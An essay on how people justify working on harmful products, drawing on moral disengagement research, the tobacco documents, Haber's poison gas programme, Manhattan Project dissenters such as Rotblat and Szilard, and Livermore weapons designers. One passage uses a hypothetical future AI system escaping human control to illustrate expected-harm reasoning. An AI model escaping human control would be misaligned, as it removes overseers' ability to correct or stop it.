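# Professionals who knowingly work on harmful products: tobacco, arms and similar industries, and what their record means for AI company employees

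## What it means to work knowingly on a harmful product

Scientists, engineers, managers and sales staff have often spent years on products that they knew, or had strong reason to believe, did more harm than good. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied how people justify such work, what keeps them in it and what happens when they object. Cigarettes are the best-documented case, but the same questions have come up about poison gas, nuclear weapons, opioid painkillers and, more recently, advanced AI systems, though people still disagree about whether some of these do more harm than good.

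In December 1996 a market research company, Research International, held twelve long, confidential interviews with senior head-office staff at British American Tobacco (BAT). BAT wanted ideas for fending off regulation and lawsuits. Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2012), in *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, later read the interviewers' report alongside the company's internal papers. The managers acknowledged that smoking raised some delicate issues, but they were mostly resentful. They complained that opinions about smoking had come to be treated as facts, and that no government would treat the drinks or car industries the way it treated tobacco. The point that BAT sold a legal product came up "again and again".

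That last point was true, but it had no bearing on how many smokers died. Fooks and colleagues cite 5.4 million tobacco deaths worldwide for 2005.

### What counts as harm, and what counts as knowing

A product is net-harmful if it does more harm than good, counting everyone it affects. For cigarettes, that includes smokers and the people who breathe their smoke, but also shareholders, tobacco farmers and the government that collects the tax. A job working on a net-harmful product does not necessarily do more harm than good itself. For example, a chemist who finds a way to remove a toxin from cigarettes may do more good than harm.

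Knowing that a product does harm is different from knowing that it does net harm. Someone can accept every fact about lung cancer and sincerely think that the pleasure of smoking makes up for it. To work knowingly on a net-harmful product, in the full sense, a person has to believe on good evidence that the harm outweighs the benefit. Someone who only suspects this takes the possibility seriously but has not decided whether it is true, and can remain undecided for a whole career.

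There is also wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information because having it would create a duty to act. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura wrote that people in authority keep themselves "intentionally uninformed" by not asking the obvious questions. He gives the example of a US secretary of state who told a presidential adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, "Just tell me what I need to know." A person needs some idea of the answer in order to avoid asking, so wilful ignorance isn't innocence. But it is very hard to prove afterwards, because investigators looking for a signed order find vague arrangements in which no one clearly made a decision.

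How much anyone can know also depends on the kind of harm. Cigarettes harm customers in normal use, and epidemiologists can count the deaths. An insider who wants to defend cigarettes has to dispute the count or point to benefits.

Weapons are designed to harm an enemy, and everyone at an arms company knows that they kill people. The dispute is over whether a weapon prevents more deaths than it causes, by deterring an attack or shortening a war, which depends on what would have happened without it. Bandura was wary of such calculations because people who already prefer the violent option tend to overrate the threat, and estimates of long-term harms and benefits leave a lot of room for that bias.

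Some harms are only forecast, such as a future AI system escaping human control. Suppose a product brings 100 units of benefit but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. Its expected harm exceeds its benefit when *p* is above 1 percent. Two colleagues who agree on everything else, but put *p* at 0.5 percent and 2 percent, will reach opposite conclusions about whether their work is harmful on balance. Perhaps no evidence short of the disaster would settle their disagreement. It is therefore much harder to show that these people knew their product was harmful than to show that a cigarette maker did, and often the most anyone can show is that they suspected it.

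One product can do harm in more than one of these ways. A nuclear warhead adds to the forecast risk of a war even if nobody ever fires it at an enemy, and making it may have poisoned a river.

### How people justify the work

Bandura observed that most people hold back from doing harm because they would condemn themselves for it afterwards. But this self-censure works only when something activates it. Bandura called the eight mental steps that keep it inactive "moral disengagement". These steps act at four places.

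People can redescribe harmful conduct by giving it a moral purpose, using a euphemism for it, or comparing it with something worse. Bandura thought these three together were the most powerful set because they not only remove guilt but also let people take pride in the work. People can also minimize their own role by attributing responsibility to a superior or spreading it across a group. They can ignore the consequences or play them down, and they can dehumanize the victims or blame them for the harm.

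A professional can be both conscientious and morally disengaged. On Bandura's account, the most useful functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no personal accountability for what their work does to other people. Someone who disowned all responsibility would be a bad employee, because they would work only when supervised.

Four decades earlier, the American sociologists Sykes and Matza had drawn up a similar list for teenagers who broke the law. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), they noted that these teenagers often felt guilt, admired honest people and thought it wrong to rob certain people. Someone who had rejected society's rules would be unlikely to do this, so Sykes and Matza concluded that the teenagers still accepted the rules and had stretched the excuses that the law itself recognises, such as accident, self-defence and compulsion. They called the stretched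 excuses techniques of neutralisation and described five.

The table pairs the items in the two lists as Ribeaud and Eisner (2010) do in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?* Most of the workplace examples are invented, but "energetic disassembly" is a nuclear-industry euphemism that Bandura collected, and the line about cigarettes comes from Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page at the University of Texas.

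| Bandura's mechanism | Sykes and Matza's technique | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself"), a narrower idea | "Our missiles keep the peace." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Implied, without a name of its own | An incident report records an explosion as an "energetic disassembly." |
| Advantageous comparison | None | "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do." |
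| Displacement of responsibility | Denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it") | "Management approved the launch. I only ran the tests." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Denial of responsibility | "Forty teams built this, and mine did the packaging." |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody") | "The studies are still inconclusive." |
| Dehumanisation | Denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them") | A sales team calls its addicted customers "junkies." |
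| Attribution of blame | Denial of the victim | "They all read the warning on the packet." |
| None | Condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me") | "Those campaigners are only after donations." |

Sykes and Matza's "denial of the victim" applies both when the victim is blamed and when the victim is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction. Nearly everyone a product harms fits the second description; a cigarette designer, for example, never meets the particular smoker who dies.

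The categories are less clear-cut than they look in a table. Bandura would class the BAT managers' complaint about the drinks and car industries as an advantageous comparison, while Fooks and colleagues class it as condemning the condemners. The "legal product" refrain fits neither list well, so Fooks and colleagues added a technique for it, the defence of legality, along with six others they found in the company's papers. Later lists are much longer, and *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* has sixty subtypes. Almost anything a person could say in defence of a job will match some entry on a list that long.

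Ribeaud and Eisner tested whether the two theories describe the same thing by giving German-speaking preadolescents four questionnaires, drawn from both traditions and from a related one about thinking errors in young offenders. The scores correlated closely enough for them to treat all four as measures of one tendency. That supports merging the lists, but the questions were about aggression and bullying among children, so the finding may not apply to a middle-aged research chemist.

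Researchers also disagree about timing. Sykes and Matza believed that the excuse comes before the act and makes it possible. In *What Have We Learned From Five Decades of Neutralization Research?*, Maruna and Copes (2005) judged the support for the theory mixed. They thought this reading was part of the problem, since it's unclear how anyone neutralises something they haven't done yet, and proposed that neutralisation explains why people continue or stop. This version suits professional work better, because someone who joined a company before the evidence of harm came in had nothing to excuse at first. The need for an excuse grows with the evidence, and by then the person also has a salary, a pension and friends at work to lose.

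New employees may not have to invent excuses for their work, because they can adopt the company's. Fooks and colleagues point out that a delinquent's neutralisations, or justifications for wrongdoing, are mostly private, while a corporation can publicise its own and try to bring society's norms into line with what it already does.

### Telling reasons from rationalisations

Any justification in the table might be true. Missiles may keep the peace, and studies are sometimes inconclusive. Sykes and Matza set aside the question of truth, writing that the validity of one technique was "not so important as its function". That is reasonable in a theory of how excuses work, but it means that nobody can refute a justification by matching it to a technique on the list. Maruna and Copes likewise reject the idea that all excuses are bad.

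Philosophers who study rationalisation reach the same conclusion. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) say that people rationalise when something like self-interest makes a conclusion attractive and then biases their search for arguments in its favour. They are usually sincere, but the causes of their belief are very different from the grounds they offer for it, as Schwitzgebel (2015) argued in *A Theory of Rationalization*. Someone can rationalise even with a sound argument, as Schwitzgebel (2007) noted in *What is "Rationalization"?*.

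So convenience is no evidence that a claim is false. What it does is make the speaker's belief worth less as evidence that the claim is true. Bayes' rule makes this exact. On hearing a manager say "our product is safe", a listener should multiply the prior odds of safety by

P(manager says it | safe) ÷ P(manager says it | unsafe).

If the manager would say it either way, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The listener has learned almost nothing and has to look at the product itself.

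The most practical test of whether a person is reasoning or rationalising is whether their conclusion changes when its stated premise fails. An engineer might say, "I stay because someone less careful would get my job." This is an argument from replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused. The premise fails if the company freezes hiring, because the post would then stand empty. If the engineer starts to reconsider, the premise was part of the reason for staying. If the engineer stays and explains instead that the industry supports many families, it probably was not. Another test, which can be applied without waiting for circumstances to change, is whether the person would accept the same argument from someone else. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a shopper, Dana, who gets the wrong change and would reason differently if it had happened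 to another customer.

The test can mislead. People often have several good reasons for one decision, and losing one of them needn't change it, so it helps if the person named the reasons beforehand. Looking for a second argument after the first has failed can also be reasonable when the underlying intuition is trustworthy, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) allowed in a blog post. Most people, for example, would still believe that torture is wrong after losing a debate about it. Some premises, such as "the technology will benefit humanity in the long run", can't fail within anyone's working life, so the test can't be applied to them. Passing the test shows only that a person responds to evidence, and they may still be mistaken. The same goes for critics of an industry, who sometimes keep their verdict after their stated objections fail.

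Rationalising may do some good. Cushman (2022) suggests in *Rationalization is rational* that it passes information between the systems that guide behaviour, so that what a person does from habit or instinct becomes available to reasoning. Summers (2017) argues in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* that sincere rationalisers come under pressure to be consistent, which can help them work out which reasons are worth acting on. An employee who has told colleagues "I'm here to make it safer" has at least given them a standard by which to judge the employee's work.

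### Leaving, protesting and staying

People who no longer believe their own justification can leave, or they can stay and try to change the organisation. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the standard account of how members respond to an organisation's decline. Exit is quick, but managers often learn only that someone was unhappy, not why, and they lose a person who might have kept complaining.

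Loyalty, the attachment that makes leaving painful, can strengthen protest or prevent it. It strengthens protest when it keeps critics at the company long enough to argue. Their threat to resign is then taken seriously because everyone knows how little they want to leave. This works only if they are really prepared to leave and someone is listening. When the threat isn't credible, or when loyal employees simply trust that things will improve, loyalty produces no protest. It only delays their resignation by some years, while the work continues.

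Hirschman also saw a trap for people who care about the harm their organisation does to the public. They can't fully exit, because the harm continues after they leave and they still care about it. The worse the organisation gets, the more necessary it seems to stay and prevent the worst. Under the premise test, a person who stays to prevent something should be able to name it and, after a few years, point to an occasion when staying prevented it.

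In a later essay with the same title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman decided that the book had underrated voice. It had treated protest as a burden that takes time, effort and sometimes money, and exit as generally no burden unless loyalty got in the way. But some people find the struggle itself worthwhile, so the burden of protest can become a benefit. The book's view of exit also needs correcting for employees, because a person loses far more by quitting a job than by switching brands of soap. Employees who speak up can also be fired, demoted or sued in retaliation.

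### Where the evidence comes from

Internal documents are the best evidence of what insiders thought, because the people who wrote them mostly didn't expect the public to read them. Fooks and colleagues ran 143 search terms through the archive of tobacco industry documents that became public after US litigation. They retrieved 7,987 documents, many of them duplicates, and studied more than 1,784 in detail. White, Bandura and Bero have coded tobacco documents for Bandura's mechanisms. Still, an email can be read in several ways, ambition and office politics affect what people write to colleagues, and staff who expect a lawsuit learn to write less down.

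Fooks and colleagues consider interviews weaker because people with a reputation to protect give self-serving answers. They trust the 1996 BAT interviews more than most because the interviewees were promised confidentiality. That seems partly right, but the interviewers were working for BAT on a project to improve its public communications. Court testimony has the advantage that witnesses are under oath and face a hostile questioner. But lawyers prepare them, they answer only what they are asked, and saying "I don't recall" is usually safer than lying. Memoirs cover years and private doubts that other sources miss, but they are written with hindsight. Authors who resigned have a motive to remember their doubts as early and strong, while those who stayed have a motive to remember the work as necessary.

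Experiments can isolate a cause in a way that archival records can't. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. More of them obeyed to the end when the authority was close by and seemed legitimate. The experimenter openly accepted full responsibility, but Bandura noted that real superiors are rarely so careless and instead encourage harmful conduct indirectly. A laboratory session also ends within hours, and nobody loses a career over it.

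None of these sources gives a fair sample of the people involved. We hear mostly from people whom a lawsuit or scandal exposed and people who left and talked. Those who kept their doubts quiet for thirty years, or who turned the job down at the start, leave almost no record. So nobody can say what share of doubters spoke up, or whether the famous cases resemble the rest. Courts also seldom force open the files of an industry whose critics turned out to be wrong, so insiders' reassurances probably look worse in the surviving record than they would across all the industries accused of causing harm.

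## Poison gas and the atomic bomb, 1915 to 1945

### Haber recruits for the gas war

When the First World War began, the German chemist Fritz Haber ran a research institute in Berlin and was famous for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Ammonia can be turned into fertiliser or explosives. Haber volunteered in August 1914. In a letter to a Swedish colleague, he said that the Germans saw it as their "ethical duty" to defeat their enemies (Friedrich and James, 2017, *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*).

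Fritz Haber's institute moved into poison gas research gradually. A British blockade had cut off Germany's nitrates, so the staff looked for substitutes for scarce war materials, and then for irritants to put in shells. In December 1914 an explosion during one of these experiments killed the chemist Otto Sackur. The institute gave up explosives and within months was working on gas. Friedrich and James found no sign of resistance to the switch to military work. A chemist who spent 1914 finding ways to save toluene could be testing phosgene in 1916 without having applied for a job in chemical weapons.

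Haber also needed scientists at the front who could handle gas cylinders and read the wind, and he found many. Szöllösi-Janze (2017), in *The Scientist as Expert*, says they "readily exchanged the boredom of the trenches" for the excitement of being experts in a new kind of warfare. They included the chemist Otto Hahn and the physicists James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Hans Geiger. The work also brought status. After the first big attack, the Kaiser promoted Haber from staff sergeant to captain.

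When Hahn met Haber in Brussels in January 1915, he objected that gas would violate the Hague Conventions, the treaties of 1899 and 1907 that restricted poison in war. According to Hahn's autobiography, Haber replied that the French had already started using gas, and that it would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. Hahn joined, and *Denn schließlich hatte ich doch selbst diese Tragödie mit ausgelöst*, a 2004 Forschung Frankfurt article on his life, reports that the second argument overcame his doubts.

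Haber's first reply was true but incomplete. The French had fired rifle grenades filled with an irritant in August 1914, but the concentrations were too low to have much effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let about 150 tons of chlorine drift over the French and British trenches. Friedrich and James cite reports of about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, while Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, puts the dead in the hundreds.

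Haber's prediction that gas would save lives deserves to be taken seriously. Shells killed millions of soldiers in the war. The US director of munitions calculated that only 3 or 4 percent of gas casualties died once troops had masks, and he concluded that gas was one of the most humane weapons available. Haber might have had a case if gas had replaced high explosive, but the armies used both. The British launched their own gas attack five months after Ypres, each side developed better masks and then poisons to get past them, and the stalemate continued. Friedrich and James cite one count of about 90,000 soldiers killed by gas and 1.3 million injured. They say Germany's economic collapse finally ended the war.

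Haber knew that gas could shorten the war only if Germany won before its enemies caught up. In 1917 he told General Ludendorff that mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year. The army began using it that July, and Haber continued his gas work after the year passed without a victory. Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021) recounts that Hahn also continued, even after Haber told him early in 1918 that the war was lost. On the Eastern Front, Hahn had watched gassed Russian soldiers die slowly and had tried to help them breathe with his unit's equipment. He later wrote that he "felt profoundly ashamed."

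By the end of the war, Haber's institute had grown from fewer than 20 employees to about 2,000, and around 1,000 German scientists had worked on chemical warfare, most of them in industry. Haber never expressed regret. His motto was "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland". By that motto, his weapons work should have ended in November 1918, but Szöllösi-Janze found that he arranged for secret army money to pay for gas research, disguised as pest control, at an agricultural institute. When a parliamentary committee asked about the Hague Conventions in the early 1920s, he said they had been the responsibility of the army's commander, Erich von Falkenhayn.

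Very few people are known to have refused gas work. Szöllösi-Janze names only the physicist Max Born, who turned down every offer and developed radio equipment for aircraft instead. His case shows that a physicist of his ability could refuse gas work and still get other technical war work. Hahn's colleague Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist, spent part of the war as a volunteer X-ray technician in army hospitals. The chemist Hermann Staudinger criticised the gas war during the war and afterwards.

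Richard Willstätter, another chemist, worked on filters for gas masks. Schummer points out that masks were offensive as well as protective equipment, because assault troops needed them to advance over ground that their own side had just poisoned.

### The death of Clara Immerwahr

Clara Immerwahr, Haber's wife, is known as the most famous objector to the gas programme, though she may not have opposed it. She was the first woman to earn a doctorate at the University of Breslau, and she gave up research after marrying Haber. On the night of 1 May 1915, after a party at their house to celebrate Ypres and Haber's promotion, she shot herself with his army pistol. Many people have since described her death as a protest against the gas.

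Friedrich and Hoffmann (2017), in *Clara Immerwahr*, checked the sources and found little support for that story. She left no known farewell letter. The much-quoted line in which she calls gas warfare a "perversion of science" first appeared in a 1967 book that gave no source for it. Lise Meitner and Otto Hahn's wife Edith both attributed the death to an unhappy marriage in letters written within days of it. An institute mechanic said decades later that Clara had caught Haber with another woman that night. Her son's headmaster remembered her coming to him with news of the attack's success.

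Other evidence suggests that the gas did play a part in her death. Her cousin recalled that shortly before she died she had described the gruesome effects of gas on test animals. James Franck, who knew the couple, thought her husband's work had surely contributed. Both men, like the mechanic, were speaking more than forty years later. The letters from 1915 are better evidence, but Edith Hahn had a reason to leave out the gas, because she was writing to a husband who was serving in the gas troops. The marriage, her lost career, depression and the gas could all have contributed, and nobody can now say how much each did.

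### A bomb to stop Hitler's bomb

In Berlin in December 1938, Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons turned partly into barium. Meitner, who was Jewish by descent and had fled Germany that summer, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split and released an enormous amount of energy. Physicists soon realised that this might make a bomb possible, and that Germany had a head start.

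Many of the scientists who built the American bomb joined because of this fear. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, helped write the letter of warning that Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in August 1939. Refugees like Szilard had trained or worked alongside the physicists who stayed in Germany and knew how good they were. The Manhattan Project, as the American effort became known, eventually employed about 120,000 people, but Meitner refused to work on it.

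Germany was not close to building a bomb. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, decided against building one because it couldn't be ready in time, though work on a reactor continued. After the war the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told fellow prisoners in England that German scientists had failed because they hadn't wanted to succeed. That explanation would have been convenient by then, but Hahn answered, "I don't believe that." British intelligence secretly recorded the conversation.

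Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had seen the danger in 1939. His first reflex was to "put the whole thing out of my mind", he wrote in an essay that The Independent quoted in its account of his life. He then justified working on a bomb by reasoning that if Germany got one, only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), a blog post, reproduces this argument from the same essay. Rotblat never imagined that the Allies would use their bomb, even against Germany. His justification therefore depended on Germany having a bomb or being likely to get one.

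### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat described his departure in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), excerpted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he was living at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, came to dinner one evening and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. His memory of the dinner forty years later may not be exact, and he said he couldn't vouch for the words. But Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start, so the remark would have been in character.

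Rotblat stayed for another nine months. *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, quotes his explanation that he already doubted the Germans could build a bomb when the Americans were finding it so hard, but couldn't rule out a shortcut. Near the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and he asked to leave.

He later tried to understand why so few others had done the same. The reason colleagues gave him most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought that any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Others wanted to wait longer because they expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared damaging their careers. He thought that these groups were the minority with a social conscience, and that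 most scientists were content to let someone else decide what happened to their work.

This is one man's impression, and he gathered some of it long after the war, when his colleagues knew what the bomb had done. The order is still interesting, because someone trying to improve their reputation after Hiroshima would probably put saving lives ahead of curiosity.

As Rotblat prepared to leave Los Alamos, its intelligence chief showed Chadwick a thick file that portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy. According to the file, he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission and for reasons unconnected with the project. But the agents had also invented conversations, and the dates they gave made these easy to disprove. The intelligence chief admitted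 that the file was worthless.

Even so, he insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. She died in the Holocaust. A box containing all Rotblat's research notes and letters vanished from a train on the way to New York, and he never got it back. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat had exit without voice. His resignation could have led everyone else who had come because of Hitler to consider whether to stay, but the cover story prevented that. The physicist Robert Wilson, who led a group at Los Alamos, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981) that he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany was defeated. He said the idea wasn't in the air, and he knew of nobody who had left.

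*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the anti-nuclear movement Rotblat helped found, calls him the only project scientist to leave on moral grounds. That is the usual view and may be right, but it would be hard to tell if another scientist had left for the same reason with a cover story as good as Rotblat's.

Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. He did not claim to be immune to the pressures that had kept his colleagues at work. He wrote "I am not sure even about myself" when he asked whether people had learned enough to avoid the same mistakes.

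### Chicago objects, 1945

Most of the organised protest came from the project's Chicago laboratory. By 1945 the laboratory had largely finished its main job, designing reactors to make plutonium, so its scientists had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about what came next. They tried to make their views known in three ways.

James Franck chaired a committee that tried to prevent a surprise atomic attack on Japan. He had resigned his professorship at Göttingen in 1933 in protest at Nazi policy and later emigrated to America. When he joined the Chicago laboratory, he obtained a promise that he could put his views to someone senior in government before the bomb was used, and he invoked it in June 1945. His committee's report, written mainly by the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, argued that America could not remain the only country with the bomb for more than a few years, and that a surprise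 attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust and start an arms race. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

Thirty years earlier, Franck had served in Haber's gas troops and tested masks by wearing them in rooms full of poison gas. He had seen an enemy copy a new weapon within months. The report's warning also fits the gas war fairly well, though we can only guess whether he had that in mind in 1945.

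According to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, the Franck Report was addressed to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Franck took it to Washington himself, was told that Stimson was away, and left it with an aide. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, attached a note objecting that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save by shortening the war. A few days later, a panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton and the Los Alamos director, Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. The committee advising on the bomb's use kept to its earlier recommendation to use it against Japan without warning.

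Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, had 70 signatures. It said the scientists had once feared a German atomic attack, but Germany's defeat had removed that danger. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility involved. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller declined to circulate an earlier version. He wrote to Szilard that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal.

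Szilard sent the petition through official channels so nobody could accuse him of breaking security. Compton passed it to the army on 24 July, and Groves held it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad, and there is no evidence that he saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the army classified it.

Compton had also asked the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, to find out what the scientists as a whole thought. On 12 July Daniels polled 150 of them on how to use the bomb against Japan.

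| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a quick surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
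| Demonstrate it publicly, but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both opponents and defenders of the bombing can cite the result, since 85 percent rejected the most direct military use but 87 percent accepted full use if nothing else worked. The most popular option is also the vaguest, because "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty naval base or a city. Compton sent the result to the army on 24 July and said that he also preferred this option. The order to drop the bomb went out the next day. Hiroshima was bombed on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, with no demonstration and no new offer of terms in between.

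None of these efforts changed the decision, and none came with a threat to stop work, which Hirschman thought gave protest its force. By July such a threat from Chicago would have been weak anyway, because the plutonium was already at Los Alamos.

### Did the reason for staying change?

The Manhattan Project is a clear case for the premise test, which measures whether people change course when their stated reason fails. Many scientists had said they were working on the bomb because of Germany. Almost everyone stayed on the project even though there was no German bomb to fear by the end of 1944 and the Nazi government was gone by May 1945.

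The scientists who stayed may still have been sincere in giving Germany as their reason for working on the bomb. Rotblat learned about the German programme earlier than most. For someone without his contacts, the reason may have lapsed only when Germany surrendered on 8 May, ten weeks before the test explosion. The signers of Szilard's petition hadn't left, but they cited Germany's defeat as their reason for speaking up, and they no longer believed that the bomb's original purpose justified using it.

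The best reply is that ending the war with Japan was a sincere new reason. On Okinawa in the spring of 1945, more than 12,000 Americans and many times that number of Japanese soldiers and civilians died, and American commanders were planning to invade Japan's home islands in November. The war was also killing enormous numbers of people in China and South-East Asia. Many of the scientists had brothers or friends in the Pacific. For Americans the reason wasn't new, because their country had been at war with Japan since 1941, and staying to finish that war looks less suspicious than finding a new justification as soon as the old one fails.

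Some scientists seem to have barely examined the argument that staying would save lives in the Pacific, which counts against it. Anyone who stayed for that reason should have asked whether Japan might surrender without an invasion, and whether a warning or better terms would be enough. Szilard and Franck asked those questions. Most of their colleagues lacked the intelligence reports and had little encouragement to ask, and Physics Today attributes their staying largely to inertia, since they had come so far and were eager to see the end of the project. The argument about Japan also resembles the one that persuaded Hahn in 1915, that a terrible weapon would save lives by ending the war sooner. That prediction was more plausible in 1945. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, although historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed and how much the Soviet declaration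 of war on 8 August did.

The surrender removed the second reason too, and this time much of the senior staff of Los Alamos did leave, returning to universities within months. One would expect this of people who had stayed to end the war, but also of people who had stayed out of curiosity, because by then they knew that the bomb worked.

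## Weapons laboratories and arms makers since 1950

After the Manhattan Project, designing nuclear weapons became an ordinary career. In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. By 1989 Livermore and Los Alamos each had about 8,000 employees, according to *At Peace With The Bomb*, an essay by DeWitt, a physicist who had worked at Livermore since 1957. Many of the laboratories' scientists spent their whole careers on weapons that could kill millions of people, even though they weren't racing Hitler or trying to finish a war.

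The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asked them why, and his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is the best-known study of how they lived with the work. He was campaigning in San Francisco for a freeze on the arms race when he debated a Livermore weapons designer at a high school and, to his shock, liked him. He described the meeting in a New York Times interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002). He later dropped his plans for doctoral fieldwork in Africa and moved to Livermore in 1987.

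Anthropologists usually watch people at work, but Gusterson had no security clearance and could enter only the cafeteria. He explained in the TEDx talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* that he relied on interviewing the scientists and spending free time with them. One designer, the father of a Stanford student, spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story, then named five colleagues, who introduced him to others. For two years Gusterson shared houses with laboratory employees. He went to church most Sundays, drank in the local bars and joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball teams.

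People who know an interviewer this well probably talk more frankly, but introductions from friend to friend tend to miss loners and people who have left. In *Nuclear Rites*, a review of the book, Yee (1998) also pointed out that secrecy left Gusterson dependent on what people told him. The book ends with fourteen pages of responses from nine of the people he studied, including laboratory workers, church leaders and antinuclear activists.

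### From job offer to first test

The scientists told Gusterson about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment, and rarely said that they had set out to design nuclear weapons. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) quotes one who called the laboratory "the ultimate toy shop". Universities paid less and made scientists compete for grants and tenure, while industry gave them less freedom in their research, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. A professor who had trained several of them told Gusterson that his most ruthless students became professors, while his kinder, gentler ones tended to go to the weapons laboratories.

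Some had more personal reasons. The designer who gave Gusterson his first interview had escaped from North Korea as a young man and wanted to help fight communism. Another, whom Gusterson called Sylvia, was a Japanese-American woman whose aunt had seen the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. Sylvia explained that she was afraid of big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on, as quoted in *Writing Problems*, a McMaster University teaching page.

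A third scientist had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student, then found so few jobs in physics that he was left choosing between work on conventional weapons and work on nuclear weapons. He turned down conventional weapons because they actually killed people, and chose nuclear weapons because he thought they would save lives by strengthening deterrence.

New employees then needed a "Q" clearance, which gave them access to secret nuclear data. Debra Rosenthal's *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990) reports that they usually got it within six months at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that turns nuclear designs into usable weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, excerpts the book on its page *Working with Secrets*. Gusterson thought that the clearance investigation and the daily practice of secrecy changed people. They came to see themselves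 as a privileged, somewhat isolated elite, felt loyal to one another and began to watch their own behaviour. Some stayed away from peace meetings for fear of looking suspicious.

Weapons scientists kept their work secret even at home. One wife learned what her husband worked on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Another man told Rosenthal, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." Secrecy contributed to this, because scientists couldn't list classified projects on a public résumé and academic colleagues gradually lost track of them.

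Young designers worked as apprentices until they got a test of their own. Gusterson described the process in a 2008 interview with the physician and antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott. Designers competed to make weapons smaller or lighter, or to get a bigger explosion from less plutonium, and review committees approved only a few ideas for testing. A designer whose idea was chosen might prepare for eighteen months, working up to 80 hours a week near the end and sometimes sleeping in the office, and wives called themselves "science widows".

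At the Nevada test site, workers lowered the bomb, which everyone called a "device", into a deep hole and filled it in. Instruments buried with the bomb had to measure the explosion in the instant before it vaporised them. The designers watched needles flicker in a control room, and within a few hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater. By the late 1980s each test cost as much as $50 million, and the laboratories ran about eighteen a year. Designers often felt a letdown after a test, as people do when they finish a dissertation.

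Gusterson argued that the tests reassured designers as well as informing them. A designer predicted the size of an explosion, saw the prediction come true and felt in control of the weapon. Gusterson thought this also made designers more confident in deterrence as a whole, although a successful test gives no evidence about what a frightened president or general would do in a crisis.

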